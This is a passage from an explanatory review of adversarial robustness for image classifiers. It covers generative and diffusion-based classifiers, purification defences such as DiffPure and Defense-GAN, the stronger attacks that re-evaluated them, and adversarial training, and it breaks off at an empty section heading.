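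The model misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, while the undefended maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough for a model to resist adversarial examples, but left open whether some other form of generative training might help.

One model, a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, did lose confidence when it was wrong. Its confidence in a class falls with distance from a stored template. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. RBF networks generalise poorly, because a template stops matching when the digit changes shape or position, and deeper ones still had high error on the training data after attempts to train them.

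### Same density, different answers

In his 2016 Berkeley lecture, Goodfellow gave a reason why a good model of images may still be a bad classifier. Suppose an "image" is a single number x. Half of the images cluster around −2 and belong to class A, and half cluster around 2 and belong to class B. If N(m) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, here are three possible models:

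| Model | Images in class A | Images in class B | Probability of B at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | N(−2) | N(2) | 98.2% |
| Swapped | N(2) | N(−2) | 1.8% |
| Blended | half N(−2), half N(2) | half N(−2), half N(2) | 50% |

All three have the same overall density, p(x) = ½N(−2) + ½N(2), so they give any set of unlabelled images exactly the same likelihood. Nothing in training that only maximises this likelihood favours the correct model. Goodfellow added that the bad model will often have a higher likelihood than the correct one. For instance, if the real clusters are not quite normal, a model may fit the overall shape better by using part of one class to correct the fit of the other.

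An obvious reply is that labels break the tie. With labelled images, training maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x),

and the second term does favour the correct model. But Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, point out how little that term is worth. Guessing at random among ten classes costs log₂10, or 3.3 bits per image. Their models needed nearly 1,000 bits to describe an MNIST digit and more than 10,000 to describe a CIFAR-10 photograph. On CIFAR-10, describing the pixels 0.03% more efficiently therefore gains as much as going from random guesses to perfect labels. A confident wrong label can cost far more than 3.3 bits, so a model that hedges between classes gives up little and avoids a large penalty.

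Their experiments used a version of Glow, a reversible network that computes the exact likelihood of an image. Trained for likelihood, it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the labels extra weight raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood by about 215 bits per image.

### Rejecting improbable images

A defender could also use p(x) as a detector and refuse to classify any image whose likelihood is below a threshold. This can fail even on unaltered images. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019), a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was given random pairs of one CIFAR-10 photograph and one photograph of a house number. It gave the CIFAR-10 photograph the higher likelihood in only 5% of pairs. The confidence of an ordinary classifier, which has no model of images, was higher for the CIFAR-10 photograph in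 93% of pairs.

An image can have a high likelihood without being typical. For Gaussian noise on 3,072 values, the most probable outcome is no noise at all, but samples are practically never close to it.

Fetaya and colleagues also found that likelihood did not separate one class from another. They gradually blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes. Every blend had a likelihood above their threshold, which was strict enough to reject about 21% of real test images, and on average the blends were slightly more likely than the real photographs. On MNIST, by contrast, only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the threshold throughout the blend from one digit to the other.

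An attacker can use such paths. The boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the classification wrong. Fetaya and colleagues adapted it to avoid rejection too. Within an L2 budget of 33/255, it fooled both the classifier and the detector on every CIFAR-10 image, but it fooled both on no MNIST digit within a budget of 1.5. A gradient attack with an added penalty for low likelihood got past both on only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look strong.

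They attribute the difference between the two datasets to how much of a photograph is unrelated to its class. When they placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, their model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it again gave blends of two images as high a probability as real ones.

A more accurate model of images would not necessarily fix this. Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which an attacker can alter nearly half of all images undetected even though the model is almost perfect. Nearly all of the first class lies in a thin shell around a ball, and the rest lies inside the ball. The second class lies far away, except for an even smaller share inside the ball. The model represents the second class exactly but spreads the first evenly over the ball and the shell.

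In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 holds less than one part in 10¹³ of the combined volume of the ball and a surrounding shell 0.01 thick. If the ball contains 0.1% of the images in the first class and one in a million of those in the second, an image inside it belongs to the first class by odds of 1,000 to 1, but the model favours the second by about 19 million to 1. The model's log-likelihood is less than 0.02 bits per image below that of the true distribution. Yet an attacker can move any image in the shell into the ball with a change of about 0.01, which also raises the image's likelihood.

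### Analysis by synthesis

The best early results came from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. For each digit, they trained a separate variational autoencoder, which includes a decoder G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. To classify an image x, their system looks for the closest match that each class's decoder can draw. The score of class c is

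ℓ_c(x) = max_z [−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z)],

where σ sets how much a mismatch counts and K(z) is a penalty for unusual values of z. For each class, the system tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. An autoencoder also has an encoder network that estimates z directly, but attackers could fool that network, so Schott and colleagues used it only in training.

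A small change to x can change its distance from each drawing only slightly, so the scores change gradually. From this, Schott and colleagues calculated that an L2 change would have to be at least 0.69, on average, to alter the answer, assuming that the search always finds the best z. They then attacked several models with many methods and counted an image as broken if any method worked. The table gives accuracy on MNIST. The binary versions first round every pixel to black or white.

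| Model | No attack | L2 change of 1.5 | L-infinity change of 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, binary | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, binary | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did best only under the L-infinity norm, the one used in its training. Analysis by synthesis did far better under the other two norms, and many of the changes that fooled it produced digits that people would also find ambiguous. Its L-infinity result was weak and improved only with rounding, which raised even an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%.

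The search over z leaves the attacker without a simple gradient, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given their defence an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by estimating gradients and by designing an attack that moved the image towards the best drawing of a wrong digit. The method has not scaled well. It needs one autoencoder per class, and in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 it classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

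### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues avoided the long search by keeping the encoder and averaging over ten random values of z, and called the result a deep Bayes classifier. Two fully generative versions classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the researchers tested their models on the simpler task of telling aeroplanes from frogs. For all ten classes, they modelled the internal features of an ordinary VGG16 network instead of the pixels, which brought clean accuracy to about 90%.

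Li and colleagues' most robust version kept about 30% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.3. Attacks that did not use the model's gradients did less damage, which the researchers took as evidence against gradient masking. They did not claim that the models would resist every attack.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences in 2020, including Deep Bayes. Deep Bayes scored each class by combining four terms: how well one decoder rebuilt the image from the latent variable z, how well a second decoder predicted the label from z, and two terms for the probability of z itself. Only the label term differed much between classes, so although the defence was designed as a generative classifier, reconstructing the image contributed little to the choice of class. Running PGD on the label term alone, with 100 draws of z instead of ten, cut accuracy to below 5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on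 CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

The classifier was also unstable without an attack. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same clean MNIST digit, the classifier got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by resubmitting an unaltered image.

Li and colleagues added a detector that rejected images with unusual class probabilities. It caught only 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks that were not designed to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images until their VGG16 features matched those of a natural image from another class, which fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

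### Energy-based models and ordinary errors

Grathwohl and colleagues started from an ordinary classifier and turned it into a generative one. The network computes a score f(x)[y] for each class. Adding the same number to every score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores is free to carry other information. They used it to define a density,

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,

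where Z is a constant that is too hard to calculate but does not affect the choice of class. Training raises the density of real images and lowers that of images generated from the model, while a separate loss teaches the labels. This joint energy-based model (JEM) classified 92.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, although training often diverged and had to start again.

JEM was clearly more robust than the same network with ordinary training, but less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation budgets. In a later comparison using AutoAttack, its accuracy was only 8.2% at 8/255. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) considers such models alongside adversarial training, aiming to balance accuracy, robustness and image generation.

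Generative training did make JEM's confidence more reliable. On CIFAR-100, its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while an ordinary network was badly overconfident. Grathwohl and colleagues also altered random noise until each model confidently classified it as a car. The images made with the ordinary network still looked like shapeless noise, but those made with JEM had visible features of cars.

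Generative classifiers may also depend less on shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the label in the training data, such as the grass behind a cow. A discriminative classifier can reach a low loss from the grass alone, but a generative one has to model the whole image, including the cow, so it has a better chance of recognising a cow on a beach.

That helps with unusual photographs, but an attacker can search for a change that shifts the comparison between two classes. With ten classes, a lead of about 20 bits over every other class gives the right label a probability of 99.999%. For a CIFAR-10 photograph that takes more than 10,000 bits to describe, the attacker can erase that lead by shifting the difference between two classes by less than 0.2% of the total.

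### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models describe photographs much better than the earlier generative models did. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a classifier. Their system adds known noise ξ to the image at many noise levels t, giving noisy copies x_t. For each class y, the diffusion model then predicts the noise, and the system chooses the class with the smallest average error:

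argmin_y E[w_t ‖ξ̂(x_t, t, y) − ξ‖²].

Here ξ̂ is the predicted noise and w_t is the weight given to noise level t. The negative of this error is, up to a small constant, a lower bound on log p(x|y), so choosing the class with the lowest error approximates Bayes' rule when all classes are equally common.

Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal diffusion model would make this classifier 100% robust under AutoAttack. But unlike a real model, which has to classify images outside its training data, their ideal model was fitted to the test images as well as the training images, so it could compare each attacked image with its original.

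Their real model did much worse on its own, so they added a step before classification. This step changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, without using a label. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | No attack | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
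| Adjusted image, ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Adjusted image, diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial training for L-infinity, with synthetic images | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

Under the L-infinity norm, most of the robustness came from adjusting the image. After this adjustment, replacing an ordinary classifier with the generative one added only four percentage points.

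The evaluation of the full system is also incomplete. The adjustment takes five gradient steps, and computing exact gradients through all of them needed too much memory, so Chen and colleagues used BPDA instead. With one step, exact gradients gave almost the same result as BPDA (69.5% against 69.9%), but this does not show that the two would agree with five steps.

They also tested an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly. It reduced the accuracy of networks trained against L-infinity or L2 changes to between 3% and 5%, but did not lower the accuracy of the diffusion classifier without the adjustment at all. The classifier may really be robust, or the attack may not suit this kind of model. A test with a larger budget would help to tell which.

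*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.5% accuracy for a diffusion classifier under AutoAttack, using adversarial examples built against a ResNet-50. The result therefore measures how well the classifier resists examples transferred from another model, and is little evidence of how it would perform under a direct attack.

Other researchers use diffusion models without Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. The competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still relied on adversarial training in February 2026, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

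## Cleaning the input with a generative model

In purification, the defender uses a generative model to replace the input with a nearby image that has a high probability under the model, then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. If the attacker's change makes an image slightly unnatural, the replacement should lack that change. Most of the robustness of Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier came from a similar step that adjusted each image before classification.

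With purification, the defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or decide in advance which kind of attack to train against. The same filter can protect many classifiers. However, a white-box attacker knows the filter as well as the classifier.

### One function to attack

If g is the filter and f is the classifier, the system computes f(g(x)) for an input x. This is a single function of x, so an attacker can search for a change to x that makes f misclassify the filtered input.

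A linear example shows how much this matters. Suppose the filter keeps only the part of an image that lies along k plausible directions out of n, and a linear unit with weights w scores the result. If P is the projection onto those k directions, a change η to the image gives

w·P(x + η) = w·Px + (Pw)·η.

An attacker who doesn't know about the filter moves the image along w. If w points in a random direction, only about k/n of the effect remains after filtering. An attacker who does know moves the image along Pw instead and keeps about √(k/n) of the effect. When k is 1% of n, the filter appears to remove 99% of the attack's effect but removes only 90% of the best attack's effect. The filter protects real classifiers less, because much of w lies along the plausible directions, which they use to tell the classes apart.

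A learned filter can also add weaknesses, as Gu and Rigazio found when they attacked their denoising autoencoder together with the classifier. A neural network can enlarge some changes to its input while removing others, and an attacker can search for the ones it enlarges. A linear projection does not add this weakness because it never enlarges a change.

### PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and ME-Net

PixelDefend, which Yang Song and colleagues presented in 2018, uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image. To clean an image x, the defence goes through the values in order and replaces each one with the most probable value within a fixed distance ε:

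x̂ᵢ = argmax_v p(v | x̂₁, …, x̂ᵢ₋₁), where |v − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

This greedy search approximates the most probable image within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), its designers reported 46% accuracy with a normally trained classifier. They dismissed attacks on the whole system, arguing that differentiating through the long search would take a lot of computation and that the gradients would vanish.

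Athalye and colleagues avoided that problem with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9% at the same budget, compared with the classifier's 95% on clean images.

Defense-GAN, also from 2018, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. G is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. To clean an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to find the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², then classifies G(z) instead of x. The attacker's change can survive only if G can reproduce it.

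On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found that Defense-GAN's generator could produce adversarial examples. They searched over z for images that were close to a real digit but misclassified. If the defence's own search were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged, and accuracy would fall to 0%. The actual search often returned a slightly different image, which made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time at a normalised L2 distance of 0.005, leaving 55% accuracy. Of the seven defences, Defense-GAN was the only one they broke just partly. Its remaining robustness seems to come from errors in its search, so a more accurate search might make it easier to attack.

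ME-Net (2019) reconstructs images without a learned generator. It deletes random pixels and fills the gaps by assuming that the full grid of pixel values has a simple mathematical structure. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 94% on clean images and 15% under BPDA with EOT at 8/255.

### Adding noise and removing it again

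Nie and colleagues attributed the poor record of purification to weak generative models and too little randomness. Diffusion models produce better images and use noise at every stage. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image up to a chosen time step t*, between 0 and 1.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from t* back to 0. Each of its many small steps removes some noise and adds a little new noise.
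3. Classify the result.

The first step turns the input x into

x_t* = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ξ,

where ξ is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases. With a small t*, much of the attacker's change survives. With a large t*, the noise also destroys what the image shows, and the denoising process may draw an object of another class. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images become more alike as t* grows. They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, and everything in that bound except the size of the attack grows with t*. They used t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.15 on ImageNet at 4/255.

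Adding noise makes the original and altered images more alike, but not indistinguishable. With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps to each value of a CIFAR-10 image, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. Taken together, however, the attacker's changes can have an L2 length about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Someone who had both images could then tell which one a noisy copy came from, with fewer than one error in a million. Because the noise doesn't erase the attack, the denoiser has to treat the change as unnatural and remove it, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

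DiffPure seemed to work in the first tests. Nie and colleagues tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with one purification run per image, against AutoAttack with EOT at 8/255. It kept 70.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data. Its clean accuracy was 89.0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure kept 40.9%, three percentage points more than the best adversarially trained network.

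With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy against an image-bending attack like the one in Chen and colleagues' tests, while a network trained against L-infinity changes kept 4.8%. This is the strongest argument for a defence that doesn't depend on the type of attack, although the best t* still varied between attacks.

### Why diffusion filters are hard to test

DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, so an exact gradient must pass back through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. DiffPure also adds new noise throughout the process, so each gradient is a noisy estimate.

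BPDA avoids the long chain by treating the filter's derivative as 1, but this works only if the filter leaves most images nearly unchanged. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that diffusion filters make large, structured changes even to clean images. They attacked 500 ImageNet-type photographs with a perturbation limit of 4/255. With BPDA, the attack fooled a classifier behind a simple averaging filter 77.6% of the time, but one behind DiffPure only 15.8%. When the attack used the gradients of a short diffusion process instead, the rates rose to 94.2% and 63.6%.

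Nie and colleagues looked for a better gradient than BPDA's using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the gradient without storing the intermediate values. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler method. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so they computed gradients by ordinary backpropagation through a version with fewer steps, then tested the attacked images on the full defence. These gradients are approximate, but they reflect what the filter does much more closely than BPDA's do.

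Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, kept all the steps. They saved the image at each step on the way forward, then rebuilt and differentiated one step at a time on the way back. The memory required stayed nearly constant for up to 1,000 steps, while an earlier method could not manage 30. To deal with vanishing gradients, they added a second goal to the attack:

maximise L_class + λ·E_t[w_t·d(x_t, x′_t)].

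Here L_class is the usual classification loss, x_t is the image at time t while the defence adds noise, x′_t is the image at the same time during denoising, and d is the distance between them. The second term pushes x′_t away from x_t at many points along the chain, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on a signal from the classifier at the end.

### The same defence under better attacks

The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same classifier architecture, t* = 0.1 and one purification run. Nie and colleagues reported the 2022 results. Lee and Kim used the shortened process, and Kang and colleagues ran DiffAttack.

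| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, 2022 | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradients, 2022 | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process, 2023 | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, shortened process, 2023 | 46.8% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | 46.9% |

Better gradients explain most of the fall in accuracy. Using the shortened process, Lee and Kim's PGD attack left accuracy 27.5 percentage points lower than the 74.4% it left with adjoint gradients. PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step also reduced accuracy far more than AutoAttack did. Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. DISCO, which predicts clean colour values with a different kind of network, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to 0%.

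Two different methods gave about 47%, which makes that figure fairly credible for gradient attacks at this budget. Their results differ more in other settings. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim's attack left DiffPure with 79.5% accuracy and DiffAttack left it with 64.1%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, the figures were 38.7% and 28.1%. All these figures are for one purification run. Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, so it may have stopped too early.

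The DiffBreak attack (2025) makes smooth, large-scale changes to an image and limits them by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares a neural network's internal features. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result isn't comparable with those in the table, because DiffBreak doesn't have to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. When Wang and colleagues held DiffBreak to the LPIPS value their own attack reached at 4/255, it fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of ImageNet-type photographs, less often than their own attack did.

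An attacker may not need to know which purifier the defender uses. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images using one diffusion filter with three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers, all in front of the same classifier. The attacks succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time at a perturbation size of 4/255. Two diffusion purifiers published in 2025 failed on 69.6% and 91.2% of the images. Because the attacker knew the classifier, the experiment shows only that keeping the purifier secret gives limited protection.

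### What randomness contributes

Nie and colleagues also tried a version of DiffPure that adds no new noise while denoising. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the random version. They suggested that the lack of randomness made it more vulnerable.

Lee and Kim's results suggest that much of this gap came from the attack's difficulty with randomness. They compared a random and a deterministic denoiser under PGD with EOT, with the same dataset and budget and one purification run. At t* = 0.1, robust accuracy was 44.8% with the random denoiser and 37.2% with the deterministic one. At t* = 0.2, it was 50.4% and 51.3%. The better attack also changed the best choice of t*, with robust accuracy now peaking at about twice the original noise setting.

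*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws. It concludes that the purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and have little ability to remove the attacker's change. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box attacker, so the test is better evidence of where the robustness comes from than of how robust a real system is.

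The length of the denoising chain seems to matter less. *ADBM* (2024) tested a deterministic denoiser using full gradients and many random draws, and its clean and robust accuracy were about the same with one step as with 100. This suggests that the long chain mainly made the defence harder to test.

Voting over several purified copies helps with ordinary errors. At t* = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim found that combining 40 separate runs raised clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed about the same, as expected if the attack had already raised the error rate of most copies.

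### Keeping the image or replacing its details

A purifier that reproduces its input faithfully also reproduces the attack. GDMP, a diffusion purifier from 2022, steers denoising towards the input so that the result still shows the same object. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two kinds of guidance and with none.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT, shortened process |
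|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Keep pixel values close | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Keep local structure similar | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The guidance raised clean accuracy but made the system much easier to attack. BPDA did not reveal this, because it gave almost the same result for all three versions.

Image compression can also serve as a purifier because it discards fine detail. Some learned compression models replace the missing detail with realistic invented texture, such as plausible leaves on a tree. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that one such model, CRDR, defended better at its high-realism setting than at its low-realism setting. On ImageNet, with one compression pass and a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy at 8/255 was 21.2% at the high setting and 8.6% at the low one. At 4/255, the figures were 34.5% and 16.3%. JPEG, which adds no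 such texture, kept 0.24% accuracy at 8/255.

Räber and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to the defence and argue that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. But their attacks normally used only ten PGD steps, and an attack on a complicated generator may need many more. The evidence is therefore stronger for the advantage of realistic texture than for the exact accuracy.

### Newer purifiers and the case for the defence

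In the re-evaluations, DiffPure was less robust than adversarial training but still far more robust than an undefended network at the standard L-infinity budgets. Several newer methods try to improve on its robustness. Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each image eight times in succession, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 66.0% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested the new defence only with the attack that had broken the old one, and didn't design an attack for it.

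*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure. To avoid losing the object in the picture, it pulls each denoising step towards a target, the input plus a random offset of limited length. The target still contains the attacker's change, so NADD reduces the pull as denoising proceeds and stops it before the end. Without that early stop, robust accuracy was close to zero, which suggests that the final, unguided steps remove much of the attacker's change.

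NADD's purification process needs fewer than 38 steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. With a single purification run, NADD kept 59.5% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under PGD with EOT at 8/255, 3.7 percentage points more than Lee and Kim's defence, which purifies each image eight times in succession. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a modern graphics processor, compared with about four seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method.

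Nguyen and colleagues also report a record of 44.2% on ImageNet at 4/255, again with one run. This comparison is less secure because they measured their figure under AutoAttack, while the 42.2% they list for Lee and Kim's defence comes from PGD with EOT. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.1% under AutoAttack, 11.6 points more than under PGD with EOT, so its ImageNet figure might also be lower under PGD with EOT. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's noise and correction steps to future work.

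Other recent methods change how the purifier searches for a clean image. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start from a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that imperceptible adversarial changes badly damaged the reconstruction by altering which visible patches the network relied on. Their defence adjusts the input to undo that disturbance, and they report the best results so far on four image collections. An attacker might be able to exploit the same sensitivity, and a thorough test has to follow the gradient through the adjustment. *TARO* reports that its purifier stays substantially more robust than DiffPure under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. It reports the same when the attacker prepares the images against DiffPure, but that test measures only how well the attack transfers.

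Purification also makes attacks slower. Wang and colleagues needed about 2.3 minutes per photograph, far longer than PGD takes against an ordinary classifier. This may matter to someone who has to alter millions of images. But Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack doesn't make a defence more robust, and an attacker who needs only one image can wait a few minutes.

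## The same methods combined with adversarial training

Most of the defences so far have been alternatives to adversarial training, which trains the classifier on the changes an attacker would choose. None of the four early methods does this by itself, but several improve a network that is already being trained this way. Generative models have helped most, by supplying extra training images.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

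Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average of the highest loss an attacker can cause:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no element of δ exceeds ε.

This is a minimax problem. The attacker's search for δ sits inside the defender's search for θ. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates the solution with an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this loop on CIFAR-10:

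1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change of up to 8/255 to each.
2. Improve each change with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current network.
3. Adjust θ to lower a loss that counts both the clean and the attacked images.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

The worst-case loss in adversarial training includes a slope term that the average loss under random noise lacks, so training can lower the loss by flattening the slope that attackers follow. Averaging, voting and generative modelling do not train the model to flatten this slope.

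### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner search and gave clean and attacked images equal weight:

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), y).

Adversarial training was the first remedy to have a large effect. It cut FGSM error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still confident in its remaining mistakes. It also reduced the error on clean digits to about 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size trained without it.

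FGSM images built against the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images built against that network itself. This hinted at a problem with the test, because a black-box attack succeeding more often than a white-box attack is one of the signs of a faulty test.

The gap was wider on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin had earlier helped to train on one-step attacks. At a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack computed on the network itself caused a 26.6% error rate. When the same attack was computed on an undefended Inception v4, the v3 network misclassified 36.3% of the resulting images.

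They explained this by noting that one-step training can reach a low training loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved near each training image that a single gradient points the wrong way. In the Inception v3 network, the average cosine between the one-step and many-step changes was 0.02, compared with 0.13 in an ordinary network. Training had unintentionally produced gradient masking, even though the gradients had not vanished and were larger than in the ordinary network.

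A many-step attack is harder to mislead in this way because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Madry and colleagues trained with one such attack, PGD, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network under the same attack.

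### Noise as a starting point

Tramèr and colleagues also found a way to get around the masking with little computation. Their attack takes a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the image out of the sharply curved region. The random step uses part of the perturbation budget, yet the attack caused more errors than FGSM at the same total budget, even on ordinary networks.

The random start in PGD training serves the same purpose. Each attack begins at a different point, so curving the loss around one fixed point no longer lowers the training loss much. The noise only sets where the search begins, and the gradient steps then find the harmful direction, which noise alone would almost never hit. The random start probably matters less with ten steps than with one, since the later gradients are computed at other points anyway.

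Randomly deleting input pixels during one-step training also reduced the masking in some of Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiments, presumably by varying the attacks. Deleting values deeper in the network did not reduce it. Keeping noise in the network during classification has worked less well. When Popovic and colleagues added such noise to adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy fell once the attack averaged over the noise.

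### Several models

Ensemble adversarial training uses several networks during training but only one afterwards. Some of the training images are adversarial examples built against other networks, whose parameters stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks, so it has to classify the images correctly. Transfer between networks defeats plain averaging, but it helps here because a change that fools other networks is often close to the worst case for the one being trained.

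Tramèr and colleagues proved that if a network resists the fixed attacks, its error rate against future black-box attacks is also bounded, provided these are not much stronger on average. Their Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of the NeurIPS 2017 defence competition, where it faced other teams' black-box attacks. They then released the network, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it, including Xie and colleagues' random resizing defence.

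Later attacks were much stronger. The attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* had an average success rate of 98.6% against seven networks, three of which had this kind of training. Even if it always fooled the other four, it must have fooled those three at least 96% of the time on average.

An ensemble can also combine the predictions of robust networks at test time. RobustBench lists an ensemble of three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks at 51.56% robust accuracy, against 49.25% for another team's single ResNet-50. The ensemble also used a different pretraining method, so averaging may not account for all of the difference.

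More recent ensembles pair a robust network with a more accurate one that isn't robust. One of these, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Single networks of similar design, trained with the same number of synthetic images, have about 93.3% and 71%. Adding the more accurate network therefore seems to raise clean accuracy by about two points and lower robust accuracy by about one.

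Averaging can also take place inside a single network. Training changes the weights at every step, and the program keeps a running average,

θ̄ ← τ·θ̄ + (1 − τ)·θ,

with τ = 0.995 in Bartoldson and colleagues' work. The finished classifier uses θ̄, so it costs no more to run than any other network of its size. RobustBench has one direct comparison, a WideResNet-34 with and without this averaging. Robust accuracy was 62.54% with it and 61.56% without, and clean accuracy was also slightly higher with it.

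### Generated training images

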